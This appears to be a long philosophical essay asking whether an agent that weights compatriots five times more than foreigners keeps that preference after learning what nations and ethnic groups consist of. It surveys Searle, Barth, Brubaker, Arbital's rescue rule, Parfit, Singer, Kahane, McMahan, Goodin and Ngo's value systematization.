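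An explanation of that journey has to mention Virginia, just as an explanation of a witch trial has to mention witches, although there were none. Both explanations require only that people had certain beliefs, so they don't show that anyone predicting human behaviour needs the category itself. But a community can make a child a Virginian by accepting a rule about birthplaces, whereas no amount of agreement can give a woman the power to cast spells. Hacking's effect therefore supports the survival of a group category only where Searle's argument also applies. It also implies that the category may survive in an altered form. If an agent learned the word "compatriot" in one generation, schools, censuses and wars may have changed what the word means to the next, and the agent's old rule doesn't specify which generation's meaning to use.

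### Ethnicity has no registrar

A court can usually settle whether someone is a citizen, but an ethnicity normally has no founding statute and no office that keeps a list of its members, so the argument from money doesn't directly apply to ethnicity.

Weber defined ethnic groups as groups whose members believe they share a common descent, because they look alike, have similar customs, or remember a migration or the founding of a colony. They need not actually be related. Weber thought this belief often came from politics. When ancient Greek cities divided their citizens into tribes, even arbitrary divisions acquired a common cult and often a fictitious common ancestor. Because such tribes come in round numbers, such as the twelve of Israel, Weber thought they were probably planned. He also noted that members of a nationality are often more closely related to members of a hostile nationality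 than to one another.

The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth moved attention from what members of an ethnic group share to how they tell themselves apart from others. In *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969), he argues that the critical feature of an ethnic group is that both its members and outsiders identify the members as belonging to it. The group continues as long as people maintain the boundary between members and outsiders, even if its dress, customs and organisation change completely and individuals cross from one side to the other. Barth found that Pathans from the southern mountains considered the Pathans of Swat, in the north, to be "no longer Pathan", because they disapproved of how the northerners lived. When he explained the conditions in Swat, the southerners changed their minds and grudgingly admitted that they might live the same way there.

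Ethnic membership can nevertheless be an institutional fact in Searle's sense. His test is whether people collectively recognise rights or duties attached to a status. Being a nerd usually fails this test, but one of Searle's students reported that it had been a real status at his high school, where everyone expected the class nerd to help with homework. A status doesn't need a prior rule either. A group can start treating someone, say Sally, as its boss just by refusing to decide anything until she arrives. Weber describes tribes that had no organised government but recognised a duty to defend one another, and that might expel families who failed to do so. Ethnic membership is as real as Sally's authority when it carries such duties. Otherwise, "member" is closer to "nerd" in its usual sense, a description that people can apply aptly or ineptly without giving anyone a claim on anyone else.

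Recognition can therefore create only part of an ethnic category. If a woman considers herself a Pathan and everyone around her treats her as one, then she is one in Barth's sense. But if they also believe that she and they descend from one man, their agreement doesn't make that true.

In *Ethnicity without groups*, the American sociologist Rogers Brubaker warns against a further mistake he calls groupism, the habit of treating ethnic groups, nations and races as bounded things with interests and a will of their own. A category such as "Hungarian" is at most a potential basis for a group. How far the people in it feel and act together varies over time, and violence can cause their solidarity rather than result from it. Brubaker argues that the Kosovo Liberation Army attacked Serbian police to provoke reprisals, which then drew Kosovo Albanians together. He also argues that organisations such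 as armies and parties do most of the fighting that journalists attribute to ethnic groups.

Brubaker calls ethnicity a perspective on the world rather than a thing in it, but he does not think it is an illusion. He concedes in a footnote that perspectives are themselves in the world and just as consequential as other things. His criticism affects some group preferences more than others. An agent that wanted "the Hungarians" to flourish, as if they were one large person, would find that it had been valuing something that doesn't exist. The 5-to-1 agent adds up benefits to individuals, so it only needs to know who counts as a member.

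### Whether social science could revise the categories

Physicists may be unable to undermine these categories, but sociologists study them directly and might decide to abandon them. Weber thought a rigorous analysis would have to treat separately the effects of inherited appearance, custom, language, religion, political memory and belief in blood relationship, and that sociologists who carried it out would give up the collective term "ethnic". He wrote that the concept of an ethnic group "dissolves if we define our terms exactly", and that the concept of the nation does the same. Later scholars have not settled the definitions. Davis, in *Marx's Lost Theory*, describes a field with half a dozen rival schools and radical disagreements about what its key terms mean.

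One reply is that people can keep using a category that is useless for explanation, as gardeners do with "weed". Sociologists who dropped the word "ethnic" would still have to report that people sort one another into Serbs and Croats, and this sorting makes someone a member in Barth's sense. The reply is stronger for citizenship, because the law sets its conditions, and these apply whether or not sociologists find them theoretically interesting.

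For ethnicity the reply leaves a difficulty, because some of the components that Weber listed can be present without the others, and either half of Barth's criterion can be met without the other. Suppose that the 5-to-1 agent favours members of an ethnic group, and that the northern clinic has three patients. The first considers herself a member and others agree. The second considers herself one but others deny it. The third rejects the label, though everyone else applies it to her. If membership requires both kinds of recognition, the northern clinic scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the agent prefers the southern clinic, which scores 10. If either kind is enough, the northern clinic scores 15 and the agent prefers it.

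Even the word "nationality" is ambiguous in this way. Brubaker notes that in the United States and much of western Europe it usually means citizenship, while in central and eastern Europe it refers to an ethnic and cultural nation that may cross state borders. He studied the Romanian city of Cluj, where a large minority identify as Hungarian by nationality. Their share was higher in the census than in later marriage and school records, and he suggests this is partly because people may identify themselves differently in different settings. An agent could understand all of this perfectly and still not know how many Hungarians there are in Cluj, since the number may depend on who asks and in what setting.

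### Nations and false history

The historian Benedict Anderson called the nation an "imagined political community", because even in a small nation most members never meet, yet each pictures the others as belonging with them. A nation in this sense, the one that matters to most patriots, is different from a list of citizens and not quite the same as an ethnic group. Being imagined needn't make it unreal. The essay *Ernest Gellner taught me three basic lessons* gives the Parthenon and Chartres cathedral as examples of things that are both imagined and real. But a cathedral stays up when people stop thinking about it, while Rée suggests in *Internationality* that nations may exist only to the extent that people believe in them.

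But people often believe in their nation because of events that never happened. Ernest Renan argued in 1882 that forgetting and historical error help to create nations, so progress in historical research can endanger them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, quoted by the political theorist Abizadeh, concluded from Renan that nationalism "requires too much belief in what is patently not so". If false beliefs hold a nation together, new knowledge could end it, though that knowledge would come from historical research rather than physics.

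The British political philosopher David Miller accepts that national identities are inevitably partly mythical. His book *In Defence of Nationality* describes nations as communities constituted by mutual belief, and defends them because they sustain solidarity in large societies of strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of nationalism, a nation's members must believe that something politically relevant distinguishes them from their neighbours, and this belief can exaggerate the difference but can't be wholly false. Weber's German-speaking Alsatians satisfy that condition. They felt French largely because the French Revolution had freed their ancestors from feudal obligations, and they kept its relics in a museum in Colmar. A historian could correct details of that story without removing the reason for their attachment to France.

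A more general reply distinguishes the belief that makes people members of a group from the beliefs that explain why they want to be members. Suppose the users of a currency wrongly believe that the government holds gold against every note. When they learn the truth, they may go on accepting the notes because each of them expects the others to, and the notes then remain money. Similarly, people who learn that their founding hero never lived may go on recognising one another as compatriots. But they may also stop, just as the discovery about the gold could start a run on the bank. Weber observed that a belief in common ethnicity tends to outlast the political community that inspired it, unless the members differ drastically in language, custom or appearance. This is some evidence that such beliefs are durable, but it concerns the loss of a state rather than the loss of a myth.

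It also matters who makes the discovery. If only the 5-to-1 agent learns that the hero is a fiction, millions of others still accept one another as members, so the nation exists as before and only the agent's knowledge has changed. If everyone learns it and the nation breaks up, the world has changed, as it did when Czechoslovakia ended. But if the myth is part of the agent's own rule, the agent's discovery is enough to eliminate the category. An agent that gives 5 to "descendants of the founder" has nobody left to favour once it learns that there was no founder, even if many people still sing songs about him.

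### Surviving and mattering

Even if a category survives, an agent doesn't have to keep valuing it. The impartial agent has the category but gives it no weight. Similarly, a historian can work out who was a lord and who was a serf, and what each owed the other, without thinking that the lords' interests mattered more.

A defender might answer that social categories can themselves give an agent reasons to act. According to Searle, to recognise something as a duty is to recognise a reason for action that doesn't depend on what one wants. If citizens have duties to one another, then an agent that recognises their citizenship already has some reason to treat them differently. But these are specific duties, which may include paying taxes or serving on a jury, and it would take a further argument to justify a weight of 5 on every cure. According to Epstein, the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel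 von Pufendorf discussed separately what property comes from, under what conditions someone owns a thing, and which norms then apply. An agent can answer all three questions about citizenship, including which norms citizens accept, and still ask whether to accept those norms itself.

Miller replies more modestly that philosophers should recognise the value of national loyalties even if nobody can give them a strong rational grounding. If an agent's preference never rested on an argument, better physics can't undermine it by refuting one. Anyone who claims that a better model must dissolve the preference therefore has to explain why, since the agent can still identify the same people and has found nothing wrong with favouring them.

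How far this protects the preference depends on why the agent had it. A patriot who favours compatriots because they have shared institutions and supported one another still has that reason after learning that citizenship rests on collective acceptance, because the sharing and support really happened. A patriot who favours them because of an inherited national essence loses the reason for giving them a weight of 5, even though the same people still hold the same passports.

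## The view that loyalty should carry over

Some writers hold that an agent that learns what a nation consists of should go on favouring its members unless it finds a particular reason to stop. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the general rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X. The name echoes "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for familiar observations. Astronomers who put the sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise each morning. Likewise, a new theory of what things are made of should normally leave an agent valuing what it valued before. The rule concerns what agents ought to do, so an agent can break it without getting any fact wrong.

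### Warmth and moving particles

The article's main example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the outside world to be warm, and merely feeling warm would no more satisfy them than falsely believing that their friends were happy. Then physicists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles, however fast they move, gives nobody a warm feeling. Some members despair and say that heat was an illusion, caused by fast particles acting on the nerves. Others say that warm water is as warm as ever and that they now know what its warmth consists of.

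Both camps accept the same physics. According to Arbital, "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a discovery but contains the value judgement that heat deserves warm feelings only if it is one of the basic ingredients of the universe. This condition is strange because emotions respond to a built-in picture of the world, which nobody had reason to expect would match those ingredients. Nobody who learns that a sock is woven thread concludes that their feet are bare. Heat is harder to picture as the sum of its parts, so the article recommends a habit of imagining warmth whenever one imagines fast particles, which isn't self-deception because the warmth is really there.

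The article then compares three agents:

- The confused agent has warm feelings, doesn't know whether anything deserves them, and wants to resolve the tension.
- The indifferent agent has erased its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back.
- The third agent values the motion of particles just as the confused agent values warmth.

The author concedes that coherence alone doesn't determine which of the other two agents the confused agent should become. Both have consistent values, and neither wants to turn into the other. Arguments for valuing heat don't persuade the indifferent agent, just as arguments for valuing paperclips wouldn't persuade a human. The author appeals instead to intuitions that the confused agent already has. It doesn't seem sensible to become an agent that values every outcome at zero. The agent can also ask what it would have valued if it had always known what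 heat was and nobody had suggested that this was upsetting.

The first of these appeals is much weaker for a group preference. An agent that cared only about warmth would have no values left if it stopped caring about warmth. But the 5-to-1 agent would still give everyone a weight of 1 if it gave up its loyalty to its nation. Only an agent that gives compatriots a weight of 5 and everyone else 0 risks ending up with no values.

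### A nation made of people, practices and records

Suppose the 5-to-1 agent concludes that its nation is nothing more than people, the things they do together and the records they keep. If it then decided that the nation doesn't exist, it would be making the same mistake as someone who says there is no heat. Under the rescue rule, the three compatriots in the northern clinic keep their weight of 5.

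The value carries over to the whole arrangement, not to its parts taken separately. Birth certificates, for example, don't deserve patriotism by themselves. People get the extra weight because of how the practices and records connect them.

The question about growing up with the truth also seems to favour the patriot. Sports fans have always known that a team is players, staff and a legal entity, and they support it anyway. But such attachment may not be very deep. The philosopher Jeff McMahan remarks in *The Limits of National Partiality* that a Chicago Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon support the Rockets.

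The rule needs amending for values that rest on false theories. In Arbital's example, the warmth-loving species had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that the fluid was what made warmth good. After learning that there is no such fluid, its members could look for the nearest substitute, perhaps electricity, but this would be a poor way to save what they cared about. The article instead recommends going back to the feelings they had before the theory and attaching those to the motion of particles, which it calls "rewind and rescue". It recommends the same for someone who believed that goodness was whatever God commanded and then stopped believing in God.

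A patriot who believed in an inherited national essence is in a similar position. The nearest substitute for that essence might be some set of genes slightly more common among compatriots. Rewinding would instead return the patriot to an attachment to certain people, places and songs, all of which exist.

Some theories don't need rewinding. The article's example is Alice, who believes in private property because she thinks effort deserves reward. She learns that property consists of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. This may puzzle her, but her theory never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she can carry it over unchanged. The same goes for a patriot who thinks people owe more to those who maintain the same institutions.

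### When one word covered several things

The rule gives a less definite answer if a single word turns out to have covered several things. In Arbital's example, the species had valued the "heat" of both chili peppers and fireplaces. By default, it should now recognise two kinds of valuable warm thing, but learning how different they are might change how its members feel about one of them. The article calls this a more complicated rescue, in which it isn't obvious what should inherit the old value.

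An ethnicity that combined descent, language and custom is an even harder case. Peppers and fireplaces are separate objects, so the species can go on liking each of them. But descent, language and custom were mostly found in the same people, so we can't tell from the agent's past choices how much it values each one. The same was true of citizenship and ancestry.

Suppose the 5-to-1 agent favours such a group. The three northern patients have the descent and the customs but never learned the language. Two of the ten southern patients learned the language from emigrant neighbours but have neither of the other features, and the remaining eight have none of the three. The agent has several ways to pass on the extra weight of 4:

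| What inherits the extra weight | Northern clinic | Southern clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature, in full | 15 | 18 |
| Each feature, one third | 11 | 12.7 |
| Descent alone | 15 | 10 |

In the first row, one feature is enough for a weight of 5, and further features add nothing. This weighting is the closest to the treatment of peppers and fireplaces, and under it the agent gives the money to a clinic full of people it used to regard as foreigners. A rule meant to preserve the agent's values has changed its decision. The agent could avoid this by deciding that descent had always been what mattered, but the rescue rule gives it no reason to think so. It could also find, on reflection, that it cares about people who can sing the same songs and doesn't care about ancestry. It would then be changing its values in light of what it had learned, as the article allows.

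### Relationships in place of categories

Philosophers have defended a similar view in a debate about personal identity. Johnston's *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) replies to Derek Parfit, who thought that the boundaries between persons matter less once one sees what persons consist of. Johnston accepts that many everyday boundaries follow people's practical concerns rather than divisions in the basic structure of the world. He denies that this makes them illusions, and holds that if the concerns stand up to criticism, the boundaries are as "deep" as anything gets.

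On this view, a national border can matter without support from physics or metaphysics. But Johnston's claim applies only to concerns that survive criticism, so a patriot needs some reason for caring more about compatriots beyond always having done so.

Several philosophers have looked for the basis of loyalty in relationships. In *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994), Samuel Scheffler describes common-sense morality as holding that people owe everyone certain things, such as not mistreating them, and often owe much more to those who are close to them or belong to the same significant social group. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* (2004), he argues that relationships give people reasons for a legitimate kind of partiality that is compatible with a universal ethics. Valuing a friendship partly means treating the friend's needs as reasons to act that one would not otherwise have.

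Reasons for loyalty that come from a shared history can survive much new information. Suppose a DNA test shows a woman that the brother she grew up with is not her blood relative. She would lose her reason for favouring him if it was his genes, but she would keep it if it was their childhood together and the years they spent looking after each other.

In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, Kolodny (2010) tries to explain why some relationships justify partiality and others don't. He starts from the encounters that make up a relationship. For example, one act of help gives the person helped a reason to be grateful, and a long history of mutual help gives both people a similar but more lasting reason for concern. It isn't obvious how to extend this explanation to nations, since most compatriots never meet.

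In *The justification of national partiality*, Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family, which most people approve of, or favouring one's race, which most condemn. The answer depends on which relations justify caring more about someone, and on how far those relations hold within a nation. Hurka proposes a shared history of doing good together or suffering evil together as such a relation, and excludes a history of doing evil together. People who paid for the same health service or lived through the same occupation have the kind of history he means, even if they are strangers.

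This defence changes what the patriot values, because membership no longer counts in itself and is only a sign of shared history. A citizen who has lived abroad since infancy might lose some of the extra weight, and a foreign nurse who has worked in the country's hospitals for thirty years might gain some. McMahan calls these reasons agent-relative, because they hold only for people who share the relation and don't imply that anyone is worth more than anyone else. A Swede who gave every Norwegian a weight of 5 would need some other justification.

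### Racist loyalties

The rescue rule seems to protect a racist's loyalty as well. A racist who learns that a race is only a group of people with a certain appearance and ancestry could reply that the value they placed on the race now passes to those people. Patriots can't simply dismiss the comparison with racism, since some philosophers liken nationalism itself to racism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rule therefore needs a separate standard for telling good loyalties from bad ones.

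One possible reason why racial loyalty shouldn't carry over is that it rests on a false belief. McMahan argues that racists don't value skin colour or hair texture for its own sake. They treat these features as signs of a superior character or intellect, but no race has a psychological profile that all its members share. They can therefore base their favouritism on the visible features, which are real but plainly unimportant, or on a shared inner superiority that doesn't exist. Racists who learn this should treat their theory as the warmth-loving species treats caloric, and go back to whatever they felt before they adopted it.

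The values beneath a racist's theory may be no better than those built on it. McMahan describes experiments in which researchers told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. This was enough to make them favour other supposed overestimators, even when the claim was untrue. If a bare tendency to favour one's own side lies beneath the racist's theory, rewinding would leave that tendency in place, and it could attach to a new group.

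A strict rule against values with false beliefs in their history would also exclude too much. Arbital notes that the belief that God created all souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery, a conclusion that many people who don't believe in souls want to keep. But the article also observes that people often choose moral principles by how strongly they support a favoured group, which is a reason to distrust such principles even when they could survive an ontological shift. The article leaves open which theories to keep.

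Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that an attachment gives rise to special duties only if it is valuable in itself and doesn't fundamentally depend on injustice, as loyalty among slave-owners does. He thinks national loyalty meets both conditions, partly because it helps people sustain democracy and social justice, but he requires patriots to respect the human rights of outsiders and deal with them fairly.

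Some loyalties within a race could pass such a test. *On Racial Kinship* defends the solidarity that many Black Americans feel with one another against the law professor Randall Kennedy, who had called racial kinship largely irrational and sometimes immoral. McMahan would support this solidarity because Black Americans share a fate as victims of prejudice. He compares them with deaf Americans, many of whom strongly favour one another. He thinks deafness is morally no more significant than left-handedness, but that exclusion from much of social life gives deaf people a good reason to stand together. Loyalty can therefore be defensible within one race and not within another, even if the two races are categories of exactly the same kind.

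### Whether compatriots have the right relationship

McMahan uses much the same argument against admiration for a national character. A common upbringing probably makes compatriots more alike than members of a race, but many compatriots will lack the supposed character and many foreigners will have it. The upbringing also teaches people to admire the character it produces, so their admiration is poor evidence of its worth. If the character is admirable by any standard, foreigners have as much reason to favour people who have it. Shared values also cannot create duties. Two philosophers who both prize rational argument may perhaps favour each other, but a real duty between them would not disappear if one converted to mysticism.

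McMahan accepts two grounds for national loyalty. Compatriots cooperate in many ways, and fairness requires those who benefit to do their part. People also owe their nation gratitude for such things as their language, culture and institutions. They owe this gratitude to the nation as a whole, so it gives them a reason to help a particular compatriot only if helping her also helps the nation flourish.

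Neither ground obviously justifies giving every compatriot's cure a weight of 5. McMahan reports the common view that a parent may save their own child rather than two strangers, which requires giving the child a weight of more than 2. Curing three compatriots rather than ten foreigners requires a weight of more than 3.3. McMahan thinks even a parent's partiality has limits, since a parent may not kill an innocent child to save two of their own, and he considers nationality a weaker basis for partiality than family.

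Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, argues that nationality never ultimately matters. He begins with cases in which states must treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under international law, a state may conscript citizens who live abroad but generally not foreigners who live within its borders. It may let factory fumes harm its own people but not people across the frontier. American law limited the liability of civilian nuclear operators to $560 million, but the limit would not have bound Canadian claimants if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada. These cases are a problem for the 5-to-1 formula. If each compatriot's interests counted five times as much, harming a compatriot should be five times as bad, but these rules protect foreigners more than compatriots.

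The rules would make sense if a nation were a club whose members accept burdens in exchange for benefits, but Goodin points out that such a club would admit foreign workers who contribute more than they receive and exclude citizens whose severe disabilities prevent them from contributing. States often turn away such workers and keep such citizens, and most people are glad that these citizens aren't excluded.

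Goodin argues instead that special duties are general duties that a society has divided up. If someone is drowning off a crowded beach, everybody has a duty to help, but a hundred rescuers would get in one another's way, so the lifeguard goes in. Hospitals give each patient a particular doctor for similar reasons. National borders divide up general duties in the same way, by making each state responsible for its own citizens.

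This kind of loyalty easily survives a change of ontology, because the agent only needs to know which state is responsible for whom. But it depends on the division of labour working. Goodin compares refugees to a patient whom a clerk forgot to assign to a doctor, and who is therefore the responsibility of the whole staff. If the ten southern patients had no government able to treat them, a state would be wrong to press the claims of the three northern patients strongly at the southern patients' expense.

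McMahan objects to explaining loyalty as an efficient division of responsibility, because no parent believes that caring for their own child is an administrative arrangement, to be dropped as soon as another would serve children in general better. This objection has less force for compatriots, who are mostly strangers to one another. But McMahan adds that rich people can often do more for the poor abroad than the families and compatriots of the poor can, so an efficient division of responsibility might not follow national borders.

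Jeremy Davis (2021) argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that partiality towards compatriots could also be justified in some matters and not in others. People already treat other relationships this way. A colleague may have first claim on someone's professional advice but not on a place in the lifeboat. An agent that accepted such limits would need to give compatriots different weight for different kinds of benefit. It might favour them when it awards scholarships and still fund the southern clinic.

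## The view that better understanding leads to impartiality

An agent that learned what nations consist of might conclude that nationality deserves less weight than it had thought, or none at all. Three different arguments support this expectation. Derek Parfit's starts from what persons and nations are, Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek's from how people acquired their moral beliefs, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo's from a tendency for agents to simplify their values. The philosophers asked what people have reason to value, whereas Ngo described how an agent's values may change, which could happen without good reason.

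### Parfit's comparison of persons with nations

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defends reductionism, the view that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of interrelated experiences, thoughts and actions. Parfit thinks most people believe there is also a "deep further fact" that makes any future person either wholly them or not them at all. Few people believe anything like this about nations. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) uses the example of the Norman Conquest, which weakened the continuity of England's people and political system. Someone who knows exactly how much the conquest weakened that continuity has nothing further to find out about whether a nation ceased to exist.

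The argument has four steps:

1. A nation's existence consists in its citizens living together on a territory and acting together in certain ways.
2. If there is nothing more to a nation than this, it is more plausible to treat its citizens simply as people and to give their nationality less moral importance.
3. A person's existence also consists in parts and the relations between them.
4. It is therefore more plausible to give less importance to the boundaries between persons, and to relieve as much suffering as possible, whoever is suffering.

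Parfit asks readers to suppose that they can help only one of two nations, and that they would do more good in the one whose history was happier in earlier centuries. Most people would not let humanity suffer more just to spread suffering evenly between two national histories. Parfit suggests thinking about individual lives in the same way. He uses an attitude that most readers already have about nations to change their attitude to persons, so his argument does little to persuade a reader who lacks the first attitude. The 5-to-1 agent could also agree with him about two foreign nations and still favour its own nation when that is one of the two.

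A patriot can also use the comparison between persons and nations to defend the importance of nations. Persons matter a great deal although they consist of parts, so perhaps nations do too. Johnston's reply to Parfit leaves room for this argument, because it holds that people's practical concerns can make a boundary deep enough to matter.

Parfit therefore needs a premise that connects depth with importance. In his 1973 essay, he explicitly assumes that when a morally important fact turns out to be less deep, people can plausibly claim that it is less important. This is a substantial assumption, because depth concerns what something consists of and importance concerns its value. Parfit accepts that there are "no entailments" here. He also suggests that the duty to keep promises is less threatened than the idea that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Promising is a convention, which may protect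 the duty from a change of view about the underlying facts. If citizenship is also a convention, as Searle's account implies, the duties of citizens may have the same protection.

According to Parfit, reductionism makes it more plausible to ignore the boundaries between lives than it would be if there were a deep further fact, but he leaves open whether it is much more plausible or only slightly. His argument therefore doesn't settle which clinic the 5-to-1 agent should choose. The northern clinic is the better choice only while a compatriot's weight is above about 3.3, so a fall from 5 to 4 would leave the agent's decision unchanged, but a fall from 5 to 3 would reverse it.

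His assumption is most convincing when someone's attitude to a group depended on believing that there was something deep about it. In a note to the 1973 essay, Parfit mentions people who dislike all Jews and who seem to think of Jewishness as a special, deep property that every Jew has equally. He suggests that if they stop believing in such a property, they may dislike those they regard as typical Jews less, and others not at all. A preference in favour of a group could also weaken and come to cover fewer people. Some followers of Hegel, for example, believed that a nation was a super-organism, and a patriot who believed this would lose some of the basis for his preference by becoming a reductionist. The 5-to-1 agent would lose less, since it has only ever added up benefits to individuals.

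Reductionism can also support a kind of favouritism. Parfit thinks that part of what matters in a person's survival is psychological connectedness, meaning direct links of memory, intention and character. These links are usually much weaker over forty years than over a day, so Parfit concludes that people can rationally care less about their distant future. He compares this with kinship. The birds outside his window are his relatives, since they share an ancestor with him, but that doesn't entitle them to the same share of his estate as his children. An agent that thought about nations in this way might give a weight of 5 to people with close ties to a particular nation, 3 to people with looser ties and 1 to strangers. Its preference would then vary by degree, with no sharp cutoff, but it would still be far from impartial.

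Some philosophers doubt that reductionism should change ethics much. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for greater impersonality. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that an egoist could accept reductionism and still hold that each person should make their own series of experiences go as well as possible. A patriot could likewise want one particular series of generations to go well. Crisp has nevertheless become more doubtful about egoism, because it depends on a common-sense view of personal identity, whereas utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible overall, does not.

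### The expanding circle and the origins of partiality

In *The Expanding Circle*, first published in 1981, Singer (2011) argues that altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect one's kin and community and has developed into a consciously chosen ethic with a growing circle of concern. In a passage reproduced in *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), he says the circle has grown from the family and tribe to the nation and race, and that people are beginning to recognise obligations to all human beings. He thinks it should keep growing until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain, because he considers stopping at one's species as arbitrary as stopping at one's race.

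This history may help to explain how someone comes to care about foreigners, but that doesn't make the trend right. The nation is also one of the stages in Singer's account. The same widening of concern that may lead people to care about foreigners first led them to care about millions of compatriots they would never meet. An agent that had reached this stage could stop there unless it had a reason to go on.

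A paper on an old problem in ethics offers such a reason. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it equally credible that people should promote their own good and that they should promote everyone's. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. The paper, by de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argues that evolutionary theory helps to resolve the conflict in favour of impartiality (Crisp later borrowed the title). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

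1. Natural selection favoured people who gave priority to themselves and those close to them, and would have done so whether or not this priority was correct.
2. A strong feeling that the priority is justified is therefore poor evidence that it is.
3. Natural selection doesn't explain the belief in universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from an impartial standpoint. People reach this principle with a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful but which also enables them to discover truths that don't help them survive.
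4. Universal benevolence therefore keeps its support, while partial principles lose theirs.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from. As Crisp recounts, Darwin suggested that if humans had resembled bees, mothers would have thought they ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on the rules of common-sense morality, but not on a principle as abstract as utilitarianism.

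An evolutionary argument against national loyalty is difficult to make because nations are much younger than the human species. Natural selection may explain why people favour their own side, but their loyalty to a nation in particular has to be explained by schools, armies and public holidays. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can accept this because they distrust any intuition that comes from a process unconnected with moral truth, and patriotic schooling may well be such a process.

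A successful debunking still wouldn't show that partiality is wrong. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, emphasises that these explanations can only remove a person's justification for a belief, which may still be true. The 5-to-1 agent would lose its justification for the extra weight of 4. To reach equal weights, it would also have to accept that people should get equal weight unless there is a reason to weight them differently.

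Showing that everyone's good counts does not establish impartiality either. Crisp imagines two options that differ only in how much happiness they produce, and thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the one that produces more. He allows that other considerations, such as partiality to relatives or friends, may outweigh this reason. The 5-to-1 agent already accepts the principle with that qualification. Its formula amounts to a weight of 1 for everybody and a further 4 for compatriots, and Crisp's principle doesn't rule out the extra weight for compatriots, though it supports giving everybody some weight.

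### Kahane's objection

Kahane's main objection is that evolutionary debunking would discredit more than partiality. Universal benevolence requires equal concern for everyone's good, but people can't act on it without knowing what is good for anyone. The belief that pain is bad has at least as clear an evolutionary explanation as any belief about loyalty. Kahane quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that relatives matter more, it should also discredit the belief that suffering matters. The views of a good life most likely to survive debunking would be unusual ones, such as a life of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

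The 5-to-1 agent multiplies each weight by a benefit. Debunking was supposed to remove the unequal weighting, but it also threatens the agent's belief that a cure is a benefit. That belief matters even under equal weights, because ten cures are better than three only if a cure is worth something.

Kahane considers several ways to protect the belief that pain is bad, and finds that each would protect partiality too:

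- Someone might say that reason independently confirms the belief. Many people would say that reason also confirms that they owe more to their own children.
- Someone might take it as given that pain is bad and then explain how evolution happened to lead people to this truth. A patriot could begin in the same way with the conviction that loyalty is good.
- Someone might give up evaluative realism, the view that there are objective truths about value for people to discover. Evolution could not then have led them away from such truths, but this would make a preference for compatriots just as safe.

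A more promising reply is that people can tell directly, from their own experience, that pain is bad, whereas few would claim to learn by introspection that foreigners matter less. Kahane answers that being directly aware of pain, or of what it is like, is different from being directly aware that it is bad. He adds that direct awareness of badness would be a source of moral knowledge quite unlike the general ability to reason on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely. A defender of impartiality could accept that, but would then need introspection to show that pain is bad and some other argument to show that everyone's pain counts equally.

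Other critics question whether benevolence is as safe from debunking as the argument requires. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence can be debunked too. Crisp argues that pure egoism is at least as safe as pure benevolence, because evolution would have favoured a mixture of concern for oneself and one's kin. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, invited younger philosophers to answer the critics in that issue, including Crisp, rather than doing so himself. He reaffirmed his view that ethics is objective, so he cannot protect the belief about pain by giving up realism.

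An artificial agent has no evolutionary ancestors, but its values also have causes. If a programmer typed in the 5 because an employer wanted it, the number's origin has no connection with moral truth. The same programmer may have typed in the rule that cures are benefits, so Kahane's objection still applies. If the agent only has a preference, without believing it is correct, there is no belief to debunk.

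### Value systematization

An agent might also become impartial by tidying up its values, without ever deciding that the old ones were mistaken. In *Value systematization*, an essay from 2023, Richard Ngo gives this name to the process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it with the way Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. A route from there to impartiality has four steps:

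1. An agent has separate concerns for itself, its family, its neighbours and its compatriots, and these sometimes conflict or fail to settle a new case.
2. The agent looks for a simpler value that covers them, while trying to preserve what it already valued. Ngo calls these two aims simplicity and conservatism.
3. Concern for everyone's welfare covers many of the old concerns and settles many new cases.
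4. The agent adopts this broader concern, and helping compatriots becomes one way of helping people.

Ngo doesn't predict that every agent will become impartial. He lists concern for "a far wider moral circle" as one human example of systematization and considers utilitarianism the clearest. Utilitarians must accept many conclusions that conflict with ordinary moral intuitions, so he thinks the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. In *ricraz's shortform*, he later suggested that ordinary concern for other people's welfare can combine into a part of the mind that pursues utilitarian goals. He also observes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their moral values but rarely their taste in food. Someone who loves their country as they love the food they grew up with may therefore never systematize that love.

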